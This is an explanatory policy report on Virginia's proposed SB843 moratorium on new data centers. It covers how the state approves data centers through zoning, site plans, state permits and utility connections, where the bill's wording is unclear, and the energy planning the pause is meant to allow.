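# Virginia's SB843: The Proposed Three-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers

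## How does a data center get approved in Virginia?

SB843 is a bill in the Virginia General Assembly that would stop local governments and state agencies from approving new data centers from July 1, 2027 to July 1, 2030. Its sponsors, Democratic senators Russet Perry and Danica Roem, have submitted it ahead of the session, no committee has heard it yet, and lawmakers are due to debate it in January, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026).

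A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data for other users. These buildings run websites, email, video streaming and AI models, and they need constant electricity, industrial cooling and backup generators. Virginia has more than 680 data centers operating or planned, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily. Most of the operating ones are in Northern Virginia, the part of the state nearest Washington, D.C. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the legislature's research and oversight body, studied the industry in 2024. According to its report, *Data Centers in Virginia*, Northern Virginia is the world's largest data center market, with 13 percent of reported global capacity and 25 percent of capacity in the Americas.

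Loudoun County is the center of that market. In July 2026 it had over 250 data centers and 53 million square feet of data center space, more than double the 2021 figure, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026). The cluster grew out of the area's internet infrastructure. In 1992 several network companies set up MAE-East, one of the first exchanges where internet networks hand traffic to one another, in an office building in neighboring Fairfax County. America Online, Verizon and others soon arrived and invested in fiber-optic lines and power infrastructure in Loudoun, according to Murph's *Data Center Boom* (2026). Michael Turner, vice chair of the county's Board of Supervisors, told Murph that the fiber gave Loudoun the lowest latency (the delay before data arrives) in the world. JLARC also credits cheap and reliable power,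 available land, large customers nearby and a state sales tax exemption that dates from 2010. Loudoun's zoning rules also made building easier.

### Zoning and the local vote

Localities (counties, cities and towns) control most land use in Virginia, but under the Dillon Rule they have only the powers that the General Assembly expressly grants, those that necessarily or fairly follow from the grant, and those essential to their purposes. If there is reasonable doubt about whether a locality has a power, courts rule that it does not (Kamptner, 2022, *The Albemarle County Land Use Law Handbook*).

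This is partly why the argument over a moratorium has moved to Richmond, the state capital. When Loudoun residents suggested a local moratorium, the county answered that its board had no legal authority to adopt one because Virginia law requires the board to consider each application on its merits. A few other localities have since adopted temporary pauses anyway.

Suppose a developer wants to build a data center that needs 150 megawatts (MW), about a tenth of the output of a large gas-fired power plant. The local zoning ordinance divides the locality into districts and sets out what an owner may build in each. If the ordinance does not allow data centers on the chosen tract at all, the developer needs a rezoning, in which the governing body (the board of supervisors in a county, or the council in a city or town) changes the allowed uses. Under the section of the Code of Virginia titled *Permitted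 provisions in zoning ordinances*, the owner may petition for a rezoning, as may a buyer under contract who has the owner's written consent. A county must decide within 12 months unless the applicant agrees to wait longer or withdraws.

A rezoning is discretionary, so the governing body can refuse one even if the developer's plans break no rule. When the existing and proposed zoning are both reasonable, the governing body chooses between them, according to Albemarle County's guidance on land use law.

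In some districts, the ordinance allows data centers only case by case, and the developer needs a special exception, also called a special use permit. This decision is also discretionary. State law lets the governing body reserve it to itself, and the governing body can attach conditions to its approval. In Loudoun, the application goes through staff review and public hearings before the Board of Supervisors takes a final vote.

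These votes can allow a data center much larger than the one first proposed. In early 2022, the company Vantage applied to build a 354,502-square-foot data center in Sterling, a Loudoun community. The site was 18 acres, 17 of them in an industrial zone and one in a zone for single-family houses. A few months later, Murph reports, Vantage asked for a rezoning and for a special exception that would raise the size to 803,085 square feet. It got both. JLARC found other cases in which elected officials approved rezonings that put data centers next to sensitive locations, so requiring a vote does not guarantee that officials will reject a project or make it smaller.

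A 2026 state law requires more information about large data centers before the locality votes. It covers facilities expected to need 100 MW or more, so it would apply to the 150 MW project. Under the Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment*, the locality must require the developer to study noise from the facility at homes and schools within 500 feet of the property line. The locality may also ask about water, farmland, parks, historic sites and forest. The electric utility must submit a form describing the substations that would serve the site and the transmission voltage it would need. These requirements apply only before a rezoning, special exception or special use permit, so a project that needs none of these is exempt, however large it is.

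### By-right development

A zoning ordinance can allow data centers by right, meaning that the existing zoning permits them without a discretionary vote. Before it changed its rules, Loudoun County told residents in a notice that neither the Planning Commission nor the Board of Supervisors reviews a by-right application. Staff check the application against the ordinance, and the county must approve it if it meets every requirement.

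Loudoun County came to allow data centers by right, without a board vote, almost by accident. In 2000 its zoning administrator classified data centers as office buildings, so developers could build them wherever the ordinance allowed offices. In 2014 the county amended the ordinance to make data centers a by-right use in 5 of its 41 zoning districts. Turner told Murph that the industrial land where the county wanted them began to run short around 2015, and that companies bought sites in office parks that planners had meant to sit among residential neighborhoods. By 2022 the companies were building on parcels they had bought years earlier, and the board could not vote to stop them.

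On March 18, 2025, the Loudoun County Board of Supervisors voted 7–2 to end by-right approval of data centers. In the districts that used to allow them by right, new projects now need a special exception, which requires a board vote, according to *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*, a client alert from the law firm McGuireWoods. The county's *Phase 1* project page lists those districts as Industrial Park, General Industry and Mineral Resources–Heavy Industry.

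The change spared many projects already under way. The board adopted a grandfathering resolution that lets certain applications the county accepted before February 12, 2025, continue without the new special exception. The project must be more than 500 feet from homes, and the developer must pursue it diligently and make no "substantial modification", which includes enlarging the building by more than 5 percent. Developers had 59.7 million square feet in Loudoun's pipeline on December 1, 2024, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Board of Supervisors passes data center zoning amendments*. That is more than all the data center space the county had in July 2026, though some of those projects may not have met the terms.

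Owners may also have vested rights under state law if the board has already approved a sufficiently specific rezoning or special exception. A later change to the zoning ordinance cannot take those rights away.

Other counties have moved in the same direction. Fairfax County still allows by-right data centers in certain districts, but McGuireWoods reported that almost every project there has in practice needed a special exception since September 2024. In Prince William County, supervisors voted on March 3, 2026 to begin an amendment that would require a special use permit for new projects in the district the county had set aside for data centers, according to Venable's *Prince William County Moves to Eliminate By-Right Data Center Development* (2026). Whether a data center faces a vote depends on the county and the parcel. Democratic leaders have proposed requiring local approval statewide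 for facilities above 25 MW in the 2027 session, according to Schmidt and Heckt's *Spanberger, Va. Democrats pitch medical debt relief, data center limits for 2027* (2026).

### Site plan and building permit

Once the zoning is settled, by vote or by right, the developer submits a site plan (also called a plan of development), the detailed drawings that the locality must approve before construction. A 2025 law moved site plan approval from planning commissions and elected governing bodies to a "designated agent", according to Plural Policy's *Subdivision ordinance; plan review by designated agent* (2025). The agent is usually a member of the locality's staff, but in places with 5,000 people or fewer the planning commission may serve as the agent.

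The agent has little room to refuse. Under the Code of Virginia's *Designated agent to act on proposed final plat*, the agent must act on a commercial or industrial site plan within 40 days, although review by a state agency can extend the time. Fairfax County (2025) notes that the limit was previously 60 days. When refusing a plan, the agent must cite the specific ordinance, regulation or policy behind each deficiency and, as far as practicable, tell the developer what correction would win approval. The agent then has 30 days to respond to a resubmitted plan. If the agent misses that deadline, the plan is deemed approved, except for any defect that would violate other laws or mandatory safety requirements. A developer who thinks a refusal was arbitrary, or had no proper basis in the ordinance, has 60 days to appeal to the circuit court.

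The building permit comes after the site plan. A local building official checks the construction drawings against the statewide building code and issues the permit if they comply. This too is a technical check, so a by-right project can go from land purchase to construction without any elected official voting on it. SB843 would also cover these projects because the local approvals it bars include site plans, according to Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026).

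### Generators, power and transmission lines

Local permission allows the developer to construct the building, but running it also requires approvals from state agencies and a supply of electricity. Work on these usually begins during the local review.

Nearly all data centers keep diesel generators on site in case the grid fails. These generators need permits from the Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), the state agency that issues air and water permits. DEQ staff use some technical judgment in applying air pollution rules, but they have no general power to decide whether the community wants a data center. The permits limit when and how long the generators may run and how much the site may emit in a year. Most current data centers use Tier 2 generators, which DEQ allows to run only in emergencies and for routine maintenance testing. DEQ also issues permits for large withdrawals from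 rivers and groundwater, but most data centers buy their water from a local water utility, which makes the withdrawals itself.

The developer applies for power from the electric utility that serves the area. In much of Northern Virginia, this is Dominion Energy. Elsewhere, it may be an electric cooperative, which is a customer-owned nonprofit. The utility determines what equipment it needs to connect the data center to the grid and when it can supply the power.

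A utility can influence the project mainly by delaying its connection to the grid. JLARC found that utilities can apparently delay connecting a large customer when the transmission system cannot carry the load, but it was less sure that they can do so when there are too few power plants. A delay does not always stop a data center from opening. The Vantage building in Sterling runs on its own plant of eight gas turbines, which the company calls a temporary solution until grid capacity becomes available.

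PJM operates the regional grid and electricity market for 13 states and the District of Columbia, but it does not approve individual data centers. It forecasts demand, requires utilities to secure enough generating capacity plus a reserve, and works with the owners of transmission lines to determine how to connect large new loads without making the grid unreliable. It does not plan the region's power plants centrally, so the utilities' separate plans may not provide enough generation for everyone. Its forecasts can still lead to a lot of construction. Turner told Murph that PJM informed Dominion in 2022 that the utility had underestimated what it would need, and Dominion is now building seven new power lines in Loudoun.

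Major transmission lines need the approval of the State Corporation Commission (SCC), which regulates electric utilities and their rates. The SCC uses its own judgment to weigh the need for a line against its effects and to choose among possible routes, and the county cannot veto its decision.

The Golden–Mars line in Loudoun, named after the substations at its ends, shows how hard these choices can be. Dominion dropped every underground route about a month before it applied to the SCC, according to Bryan Turner, a lawyer for residents of the Loudoun Valley Estates neighborhood. Dominion's preferred overhead route would have done less harm to homes but passed closer to two schools, and the county school board refused to grant the easements it needed. On June 29, 2026, the SCC approved a backup route through the neighborhood and ruled that burying the lines was not feasible. The school board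 and the homeowners' association asked the SCC to reconsider. It declined, and the dispute went to the Virginia Supreme Court. If a homeowner on the route still refuses to give up land, Dominion will have to take it by eminent domain through the county circuit court and pay compensation.

In these cases, DEQ reviews the environmental effects of the proposed line. Amy Weinhouse, a lawyer for the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group, complained to Murph that the review sometimes arrives after the deadline for public comment. Her larger objection is that the SCC considers each line separately and never analyzes the combined effect of all the lines that serve data centers. Local governments similarly decide on one parcel at a time. PJM and the utilities add up the expected demand so they can meet it, but nobody in this process is responsible for deciding how many data centers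 Virginia should have.

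## What would SB843 forbid?

SB843 would forbid localities from granting land use approvals for new data centers, and state agencies from issuing permits for them, for three years. Companies could still buy land, draw up plans and run their existing data centers. The reported clauses include no fine for developers and no power to cancel approvals or permits already granted.

Reporters have mostly paraphrased SB843, and their versions differ on points that would determine whether some projects could proceed. HB1515, an older House bill proposing a shorter moratorium, uses much of the same vocabulary and is a partial guide to the missing details. A House subcommittee voted in February 2026 to carry it over to the 2027 session (Cardinal News, 2026). HB1515's text shows how Virginia's drafters have written this kind of ban before, though Perry may have worded SB843 differently.

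### Local approvals

SB843 would bar localities from approving a rezoning, special exception, special use permit or site plan for a data center, according to Potomac Local News, which summarized an article in Loudoun Now. *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia* (Scott, 2026), which summarized the Richmond Times-Dispatch, instead lists a rezoning, special-use permit, site plan or plan of development. The lists probably differ only because some of these approvals go by two names. Together, they contain exactly the five approvals in HB1515. That bill's text, published by the Virginia General Assembly, provides that no locality "shall grant final approval" of an application for any of them.

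Because the ban includes site plans, it covers by-right projects. In November 2026, a very large data center was under construction near Ashland, in Hanover County, after the county permitted it by right, with no public hearing or vote, according to *In Hanover County, environmental groups rally for statewide data center moratorium* (Heckt, 2026). A moratorium on only rezonings and special exceptions would not stop a project like that, but SB843 would if the project still lacked an approved site plan on July 1, 2027.

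The accounts disagree mainly about building permits. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily reported that the bill would block localities, DEQ and the SCC from approving "any data center building permits". That cannot be literally right for the two state agencies, because local building officials issue building permits. The reporter may have meant approvals in general. SB843 probably does not cover building permits, since Potomac Local News, Scott and HB1515 all leave them out.

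If so, a developer with an approved site plan could still get a building permit during the moratorium. A company might also be able to put servers in an existing warehouse if the zoning allows it and the locality does not require a new site plan.

Proposed bans in Georgia and New York clearly cover building permits. The Georgia General Assembly's *H. B. 1059* would stop local governments from issuing permits, licenses or certificates under several titles of the state code for the construction or development of a data center. New York's Senate Bill S.9144 would cover state or local permits "of any kind" for siting, construction or the start of operation, according to DLA Piper's *New York proposes moratorium on data center permits* (2026).

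If SB843 repeats the phrase "final approval" from HB1515, a county could still accept an application, have its staff review it and hold hearings, as long as the governing body did not take the final vote. Developers could then use the three years to prepare, and boards could face a queue of finished applications in July 2030. If SB843 instead bars any approval, localities might have to stop earlier, for example before a planning commission approves a preliminary plan.

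HB1515 also covers only applications "for the siting of a new data center". An owner could ask a county to rezone farmland for general industry without naming a future user. Even if the new district allowed data centers by right, the board could argue that it had not approved one. The ban would still apply to the project at the site plan stage.

### State permits and electricity

SB843 would also stop the state from issuing permits, certificates, registrations, licenses or any other approval, according to Potomac Local News. This part of the ban covers where and how companies develop data centers, their interconnection and distribution service, on-site power generation, and related services. Scott says it would bind the SCC, DEQ "and any other state agency," so it could include the Virginia Department of Transportation, which issues permits for new entrances onto state roads, if a driveway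 counts as part of a data center's development.

HB1515's ban applies only to localities. Perry's SB843 would also cover state agencies, so it would reach projects that need nothing more from local government.

During the moratorium, DEQ could not issue air permits for a data center's backup generators. A developer also could not avoid the grid by building a private gas plant, as Vantage did in Sterling, because the plant would need an air permit too.

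The bill's effect on grid connections is less clear. Electric utilities arrange distribution service, which is the delivery of power to customers over local lines. Dominion Energy and the electric cooperatives are not state agencies, and the SCC does not ordinarily vote on each new customer. According to Cardinal News, one 2026 proposal would have had the SCC consider whether there was enough energy, capacity and grid infrastructure.

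If SB843 bars only state approvals, a utility with spare capacity at a nearby substation might still be free to connect a data center. Krishnan's *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium* (2026) supports this narrower reading, describing the bill as blocking local approvals and state permits for new data centers and "related energy infrastructure".

According to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, the bill would go further and block work on distribution lines, on-site power plants and similar projects if they "solely serve data centers". If the bill forbids the lines themselves, it would bind the utilities as well as the agencies. At a rally in Hanover County in November, more than a dozen environmental groups asked for a pause on grid connections as well as permits, a demand SB843 would meet only on this broader reading. "Not one more hookup if it means another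 Virginian loses their property," said Elena Schlossberg of the Coalition to Protect Prince William County, whom Heckt quoted.

The word "solely" could also exempt shared equipment. A substation built for one data center would fall under the ban, but one that also supplied a neighborhood might not. Utilities often have good engineering reasons to serve several customers from the same equipment, so the exception could be large. A utility could also add a few other customers to a project to qualify.

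Transmission lines raise the same problem on a larger scale. Perry complained that "massive transmission lines threaten our homes, schools, churches, and farms" when she released the bill, according to Potomac Local News. The reported clauses mention distribution and interconnection but not transmission. High-voltage lines are usually part of a network that supplies a whole area. If the ban covers only projects that solely serve data centers, the SCC could probably still approve a line like Golden–Mars during the moratorium, even if data centers were the main reason for building it. A short line to a single data center's substation would be easier to block.

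Read very literally, SB843 could stop the SCC from giving "any" approval for data centers' electric distribution service, including approval of their rates. Dominion has a new rate class, GS5, for its largest customers, and Heckt reports an effort to shift more of the cost of transmission lines onto them. Blocking rate approvals could delay that change, which is meant to protect other ratepayers. Perry has said that she wants to protect ratepayers, so she probably doesn't intend this, and a sentence exempting rate cases would remove the doubt.

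### The start and end dates

The moratorium would begin on July 1, 2027, more than eight months after Perry released the bill and five and a half months after the session opens on January 13. Until then, localities and agencies could keep approving data centers under the existing rules.

Some applications could get through in that time. Under the 40-day limit for site plans, a complete plan filed on May 21, 2027 would need a decision by June 30. If a state agency also had to review the plan, the decision could come too late. A rezoning can take a year, so a developer who had not applied by the time the session opened would need a county willing to move quickly. Schlossberg's group wants a pause that starts immediately. "We don't have six months, we don't have a year," she said at the Hanover rally.

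SB843 would expire on July 1, 2030. HB1515 would lift its ban once utilities had fulfilled all pending requests from data centers for interconnection to distribution service, or on July 1, 2028, whichever came first. A South Carolina bill, H 5526, would prohibit local approvals until the legislature adopts a "comprehensive oversight framework", according to a table by the Rockefeller Institute, a policy research center.

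Developers would know how long they had to wait because the end date is fixed. The ban would also end in 2030 even if the state had not finished the planning the pause is for, unless the General Assembly extended it.

### What counts as a new data center?

Neither Potomac Local News nor Scott reports how SB843 defines a data center or gives a minimum size. If SB843 follows earlier Virginia bills, the minimum is low. The Rockefeller Institute lists the threshold in HB1515 as 1 MW. HB1515 takes its definition from the state tax code. Roem used the same definition in SB94, a 2026 bill that would have restricted new data centers to industrial land, according to the text published by the Virginia General Assembly.

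A 1 MW threshold would exempt an ordinary office server room but cover many facilities far smaller than the ones that draw protests. The threshold in Virginia's 2026 siting law is 100 MW. Most of the other states' moratorium bills in the Rockefeller Institute's table also have higher thresholds: 5 MW in South Carolina, 25 MW in Pennsylvania, 50 MW in South Dakota and 100 MW in Vermont. A bill with no threshold would cover even more facilities, and officials would have to decide when a room full of computers counts as a data center.

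The word "new" is just as important. Heckt describes a pause on approving "any new data centers", and *State Senator Files Legislation for Three-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers* (Thompson, 2026) describes the bill in nearly the same way. The word clearly applies to a data center built on an empty field, but less clearly to a third building on a campus that already has two, or to a floor added to an existing building. In those cases, the company could argue that it was enlarging an old data center.

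The South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 232* (2026) would ban building or expanding hyperscale data centers, the largest facilities, as well as expanding a smaller data center to hyperscale. The reported clauses of SB843 contain nothing similar about expansion. Its drafters could set a limit on growth, like the 5 percent limit in Loudoun's grandfathering resolution.

The ban on state permits could also affect data centers that are already operating. Potomac Local News's description of the ban does not limit it to new facilities. For example, an operator might need a DEQ permit to replace old diesel generators with cleaner ones. If the ban covers every data center, DEQ could not issue that permit, and the old generators might keep running until 2030. The moratorium that New York lawmakers passed exempts permit renewals and modifications, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature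 Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval*.

### Pending applications and earlier approvals

About 280 data centers in Virginia are still at the planning or proposal stage, according to Heckt. Many will have only some of their approvals by July 2027, so how the bill treats unfinished projects may affect more construction than any other detail in it.

Unless its full text contains an exemption, SB843 would block pending applications as well as new ones. Its reported clauses, like HB1515, forbid final approval, so the date on which a developer applied makes no difference. Roem's SB94 would have restricted only applications submitted on or after July 1, 2026.

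Approvals granted before the start date would probably remain valid, since a law that forbids future approvals does not normally undo past ones. The Georgia bill explicitly exempts permits issued before its ban begins, but no similar exemption appears in the accounts of SB843.

An existing approval may be of little use if a project still needs others. New York considered two ways of treating such projects. S.9144, the earlier proposal, would leave existing permits in force but block any further permits that an unfinished data center needed, according to DLA Piper. The bill that the legislature later passed exempts projects that have begun construction. It is also much narrower, since it would pause only one state agency's approvals, for one year, for data centers of 20 MW or more. As reported, SB843 is closer to S.9144.

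### Three invented projects

Suppose a developer applies in March 2027 to rezone farmland for a 150 MW data center, and the county board has not voted by July 1. The board could not approve the application before July 2030, because rezoning is on both detailed lists of local approvals and 150 MW is above every threshold in the bills described here.

State law would still require the board to decide by March 2028, unless the developer withdrew or agreed to wait. The board could comply with both laws by refusing the rezoning. If the developer agreed to a long extension, the county might be able to keep the application open and vote when the moratorium ended. None of the reported clauses suspends the 12-month deadline. If the bill suspended it, counties would not have to refuse projects only because the deadline had arrived.

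If the board approved the rezoning on June 30, 2027, the developer would keep it but would still need a site plan.

In this case, the land is already zoned to allow data centers by right. The developer submits a site plan in August 2027 that meets every local requirement. Under current law, the county's designated agent would have to approve the plan, but SB843 would forbid the agent from approving it.

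The agent would still have to answer the developer within 40 days and explain any refusal. The agent would presumably cite the moratorium, a problem the developer could not fix by changing the drawings. If the developer resubmitted the plan and the agent missed the 30-day deadline for a second answer, the law would ordinarily treat the plan as approved. The county could reply that the moratorium overrides this rule, or that the exception for violations of other laws applies. Both arguments seem reasonable, but the General Assembly could avoid the dispute by suspending the deadlines for data centers.

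The date of approval could change the outcome. If the agent approved the same site plan in June 2027, the developer would next ask for a building permit. The building official could issue it if SB843 covers only the five approvals in HB1515. If Williamsburg Yorktown Daily is right that the bill also covers building permits, the official could not issue one, and the developer would have an approved plan but could not start building. The owner might then claim a vested right to continue, which the courts would have to decide.

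The last project has all its local approvals, including a building permit, and its walls are up, but it has no grid connection and no permit for its backup generators. The local part of SB843 no longer matters to this developer, who could probably finish the building.

DEQ could not issue the generator permit before July 2030. All the detailed accounts support this. Potomac Local News lists on-site generation, and Scott and Williamsburg Yorktown Daily both name DEQ. An exemption for projects under construction would change this, but the reported clauses do not include one.

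Whether a data center could connect to the grid would depend on what the utility has to build. If the utility can serve it from existing equipment without new SCC approval, a ban on state approvals might not prevent the connection. If the data center needs its own transmission line and the SCC has not approved one, the project would probably have to wait. A new line that also served homes and other businesses might be allowed because it would not solely serve data centers. If the bill forbids the distribution lines themselves, the utility could not build a dedicated one even where it needs no state approval.

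Even with a grid connection, the data center would have no permitted generators, and few companies would want to run important services without backup power. The developer could try to rely on batteries or leave the building empty until 2030. An otherwise identical data center that received its generator permit on June 30, 2027 would not face that choice.

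## What planning is the three-year pause meant to allow?

The pause would give Virginia time to "build a plan for grid, transmission, and ratepayer impacts," according to Potomac Local News. As reported, planning is SB843's stated purpose, but none of the bill's clauses requires anyone to write that plan.

### Who would write the plan?

The clauses that Potomac Local News and Scott describe contain only prohibitions and dates. None of them assigns anyone to write a plan, sets a deadline for one, funds it, or requires utilities, state agencies or localities to follow it. Perry doesn't mention a plan either in the statement that Potomac Local News quotes. She said the state cannot "keep rubber-stamping new data centers" when it can't manage the existing ones.

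The General Assembly could order a plan in an amendment to SB843, in another bill, or in the state budget. Lawmakers would need the plan by late 2029, about two and a half years into the pause, if they wanted new rules in place when the moratorium ended. New Virginia laws normally take effect on July 1, so they would have to pass those rules in the session that opens in January 2030.

Other governments have tied their pauses to specific work. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York paused state permits for the largest data centers for up to one year while the state develops siting, energy and environmental standards, according to McGuireWoods (2026). In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused new grid connections for data centers until the state completes an audit. The Virginia city of Chesapeake has paused applications while it amends its comprehensive plan, the document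 that guides its land use decisions, according to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026).

Some planning will go on whether or not SB843 passes. Dominion files long-range plans with the SCC, PJM forecasts demand across its region, and Governor Abigail Spanberger has released an energy plan that addresses data center growth, according to Canary Media's *Virginia's new energy plan*. A statewide data center plan would have to settle how much demand to expect, which power plants and transmission lines to build for it, and where to put the data centers.

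### How much demand should Virginia expect?

Virginia is the only state where data centers use more than 20 percent of the electricity, and their share could reach 39 to 57 percent by 2030. Seltzer's *Data center regulation was a hot topic in General Assembly* reports these figures from the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry. If everyone else in Virginia uses the same amount of electricity in both cases, data centers would use about twice as much at 57 percent as at 39 percent.

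Dominion forecasts peak demand, which determines how many power plants and lines the system needs. In a January letter to PJM, Dominion Energy (2026) reported that the data centers it serves drew 4 gigawatts (GW) at the system's peak in 2025 and forecast that they would draw 16.6 GW by 2046. The increase of 12.6 GW, or 12,600 MW, equals the demand of 84 data centers of 150 MW each, all running at full power.

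Dominion starts its forecast of data center demand with meter readings that go back to 2013. It models its seven largest or fastest-growing data center customers separately and the other 45 or so as a group, then adds the results together for a high forecast. It also models the whole industry at once for a low forecast, and sends PJM the average of the two. The result depends heavily on a few companies, and could change noticeably if one of the seven moved its expansion to another state.

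PJM uses Dominion's figures in its own regional forecast, so the two forecasts are not independent. The legislature has an outside check in JLARC's own 2024 forecast, which largely matched PJM's latest forecast at the time. One 2026 proposal would have required the SCC to check PJM's numbers regularly.

Forecasts can also change quickly. Demand in Dominion's territory had declined slightly for ten years when PJM recognized in 2022 that data centers in Loudoun were about to increase it exponentially, according to a timeline of the county's industry published by Howell Township, Michigan. A plan based on the 2021 trend would have been out of date a year later. Virginia's plan would need regular updates and guidance on what the state should do if demand is well above or below the main forecast.

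### Why do contracts exceed the forecast?

Dominion's contracts with data centers covered about 47 GW in September 2025 and more than 48 GW that December, according to *Dominion Energy Secures Over 5GW of New Contracted Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026). Webull reported that the total was above 53 GW by mid-2026. That is more than three times the peak Dominion forecasts for 2046.

In July 2025, most of this capacity (30.1 GW of the 47 GW) was under engineering letters of authorization, which commit the customer to very little. A developer who controls a site and has submitted an engineered site plan can sign one and deposit $250,000. Dominion then spends 9 to 12 months working out what equipment the site needs, what it will cost and when power could arrive. The developer can withdraw afterward, and Dominion does not count these letters as firm demand.

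A developer that wants to go ahead has 90 days after the study to request a construction letter of authorization, and another 90 days to sign it. Dominion then reserves capacity for the project. If the developer cancels, it must repay what Dominion has spent. These letters covered 7.1 GW in July 2025. The last contract is the electric service agreement, which the customer must sign before Dominion will install a meter and supply power. Those agreements covered 9.8 GW.

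Data center demand peaked at 4 GW that year, about 41 percent of the 9.8 GW under service agreements. A customer contracts for the most power it might need, then may take years to fill the building with servers. Customers also don't all reach their maximum demand at the same hour.

Dominion argues that its service agreements and construction letters support its forecast because they total 16.9 GW, slightly more than the 16.6 GW of demand it expects in 2046. This check is weak because it compares contracted capacity with actual demand. If customers kept drawing only 41 percent of what they contracted for, 16.9 GW of contracts would produce a peak of about 7 GW. To reach 16.6 GW, data centers would have to use much more of their contracted capacity, or many of the projects now under study would have to open. Both could happen, since newer buildings are still filling up and more than 20 years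 of the forecast remain.

Customers have been slower to sign service agreements than engineering letters. Utility Dive reported that total contracted capacity rose by about 7 GW in the first part of 2025, but capacity under service agreements rose by only 1 GW, from 8.8 to 9.8 GW. Capacity under service agreements had reached about 12 GW by mid-2026.

SB843 might not stop the total under contract from growing. Unless its ban on interconnection applies to utilities, developers could keep paying Dominion for studies, and those who expected approvals to resume in 2030 would have good reason to join the queue early. Planners should therefore not treat a rise in contracts during the moratorium as proof that all those data centers will be built.

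### Power plants, lines and locations

The next decision is how much of the expected demand Virginia should try to meet. JLARC found that building enough infrastructure for all of it would be very difficult, and that even meeting half would be difficult. A plan could limit growth or let data centers connect only as new supply became available. If the state builds for demand that never arrives, somebody has to pay for the unused equipment, and if it builds too little, the grid becomes less reliable.

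Dominion has already proposed building nearly 9 GW of new gas-fired power plants in the long-range plan it filed with the SCC on October 15, 2026, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Dominion Talks Batteries, Plans 9 GW of Gas; Merger Nears Showdown* (2026). That exceeds the capacity of all its current gas plants in Virginia. In its own plan, the state would have to decide whether to accept that much new gas, especially since Spanberger's plan keeps the state's climate law in place.

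Chris Miller, president of the Piedmont Environmental Council, told Seltzer that supplying the data centers would require tripling the electric system and investing $400 billion to $500 billion in infrastructure. Miller's group campaigns for tighter limits on the industry, so planners would want an independent estimate. But even half that amount would be a very large investment.

The need for new transmission lines depends on where the data centers go. A cluster far from power plants, like Loudoun's, needs long lines to bring electricity in. Planners could steer new data centers toward counties where existing lines have spare capacity, but those counties may not want them. The General Assembly could offer such counties money, limit their zoning powers, or make the plan advisory. An advisory plan would be easiest to pass, but any county could ignore it.

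Water needs could also rule out some locations. By some estimates, a large data center can use 5 million gallons a day for cooling. JLARC found in 2024 that the industry's water use was sustainable but rising. Miller argues that parts of that finding are out of date, and that no central report shows how much water the industry uses now. The Virginia Conservation Network's *Bill of the Day* makes the same complaint about both water and electricity. Collecting these figures would be a sensible first step for the planners, and the state could start without a moratorium.

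### What could be finished by July 2030?

Three years is enough time to write a plan, but not to build most of what it might recommend. On Dominion's schedule for connecting a data center, transformers and other equipment with long lead times usually go into service about three years after the customer's order. A connection ordered on July 1, 2027, would typically be ready at about the time the moratorium ends.

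A customer that only begins its engineering study that day would wait longer. If the study took nine months, the customer signed the construction letter immediately afterward, and equipment took three years, the wait would last until April 2031. If the study took 12 months and the customer used the full 180 days to request and sign the letter, it would last until about the start of 2032.

New transmission lines can take longer still. Dominion announced a line between its Wishing Star and Mars substations in Loudoun in 2022, according to a timeline from the Central Pines Regional Council, a planning body in North Carolina. The SCC did not approve the nearby Golden–Mars line until June 2026, four years after PJM's warning about demand in Loudoun. If a line proposed in 2028 took as long to win approval, construction would not start until 2032. A short line could be much quicker if the landowners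 along it did not object.

For power plants, the best-documented example is Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind, a 2.6 GW project. Dominion first filed for it in 2021. Five years later, in mid-2026, the project was 81 percent complete, and its 31 installed turbines could generate just over 450 MW. Offshore wind is an imperfect guide to other plants because of its size and the difficulty of building at sea. Even so, Utility Dive reported that Dominion's chief executive, Bob Blue, called the project "the fastest way to get 2.6 GW on the grid" in late 2025.

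The Virginia State Corporation Commission reported in 2025 that owners of utility-scale power projects must coordinate with the local utility and PJM, the grid operator, before a new plant can connect, and that some projects also need the commission's approval.

By July 2030, Dominion could probably finish the wind farm and the connections for which customers order equipment by mid-2027. It could also finish some transmission lines that the SCC has already approved, if the courts allow them. Its planned gas plant in Chesterfield County, south of Richmond, is further along than the rest of the 9 GW. Most of the other plants will probably come later, since Dominion only filed the plan for them in October 2026.

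Demand would keep growing during the moratorium because existing customers could keep adding servers. About 12 GW of capacity is already under service agreements, three times the data centers' peak demand in 2025. Some of the new supply would go to these customers. SB843 could also delay part of the construction if it blocks power lines and plants that serve only data centers. An exemption for projects in an approved state plan would avoid that delay.

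### HB591

The General Assembly will also have another chance to set a statewide policy in 2027. HB591, sponsored by Delegate Shelly Simonds, would commit Virginia to encouraging "the responsible operation of data centers" while supporting a reliable grid, affordable electricity and renewable energy. It has six aims, according to the text of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 591* (2026):

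- share information among data centers, state agencies and grid operators about energy use, connection times and obstacles to renewable energy;
- give data centers incentives to cut their demand at peak times and install energy storage;
- encourage them to adjust their consumption to the supply of renewable power;
- make large data centers pay their fair share of infrastructure investments;
- require them to report on water use, energy use and sustainability;
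- protect them from foreign adversaries through better cybersecurity, physical security and supply chains.

Several of these would help planners, particularly the reporting requirement. But the House weakened that requirement by changing "energy and water usage" to "water and aggregated energy usage." If "aggregated" means a company may report one combined figure for all its facilities, the reports would show how much electricity it uses in Virginia but not where. Planners would need the figure for each site to decide which substations and lines to expand.

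HB591 does not order a written plan, a demand forecast or a map of suitable sites. It also doesn't list the agencies responsible for its aims or define how much they must do, according to the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026). The department found that the bill needed no budget amendment, but it could not determine the bill's cost. The state's economic development agency expected the bill to raise data centers' compliance costs and perhaps drive some elsewhere.

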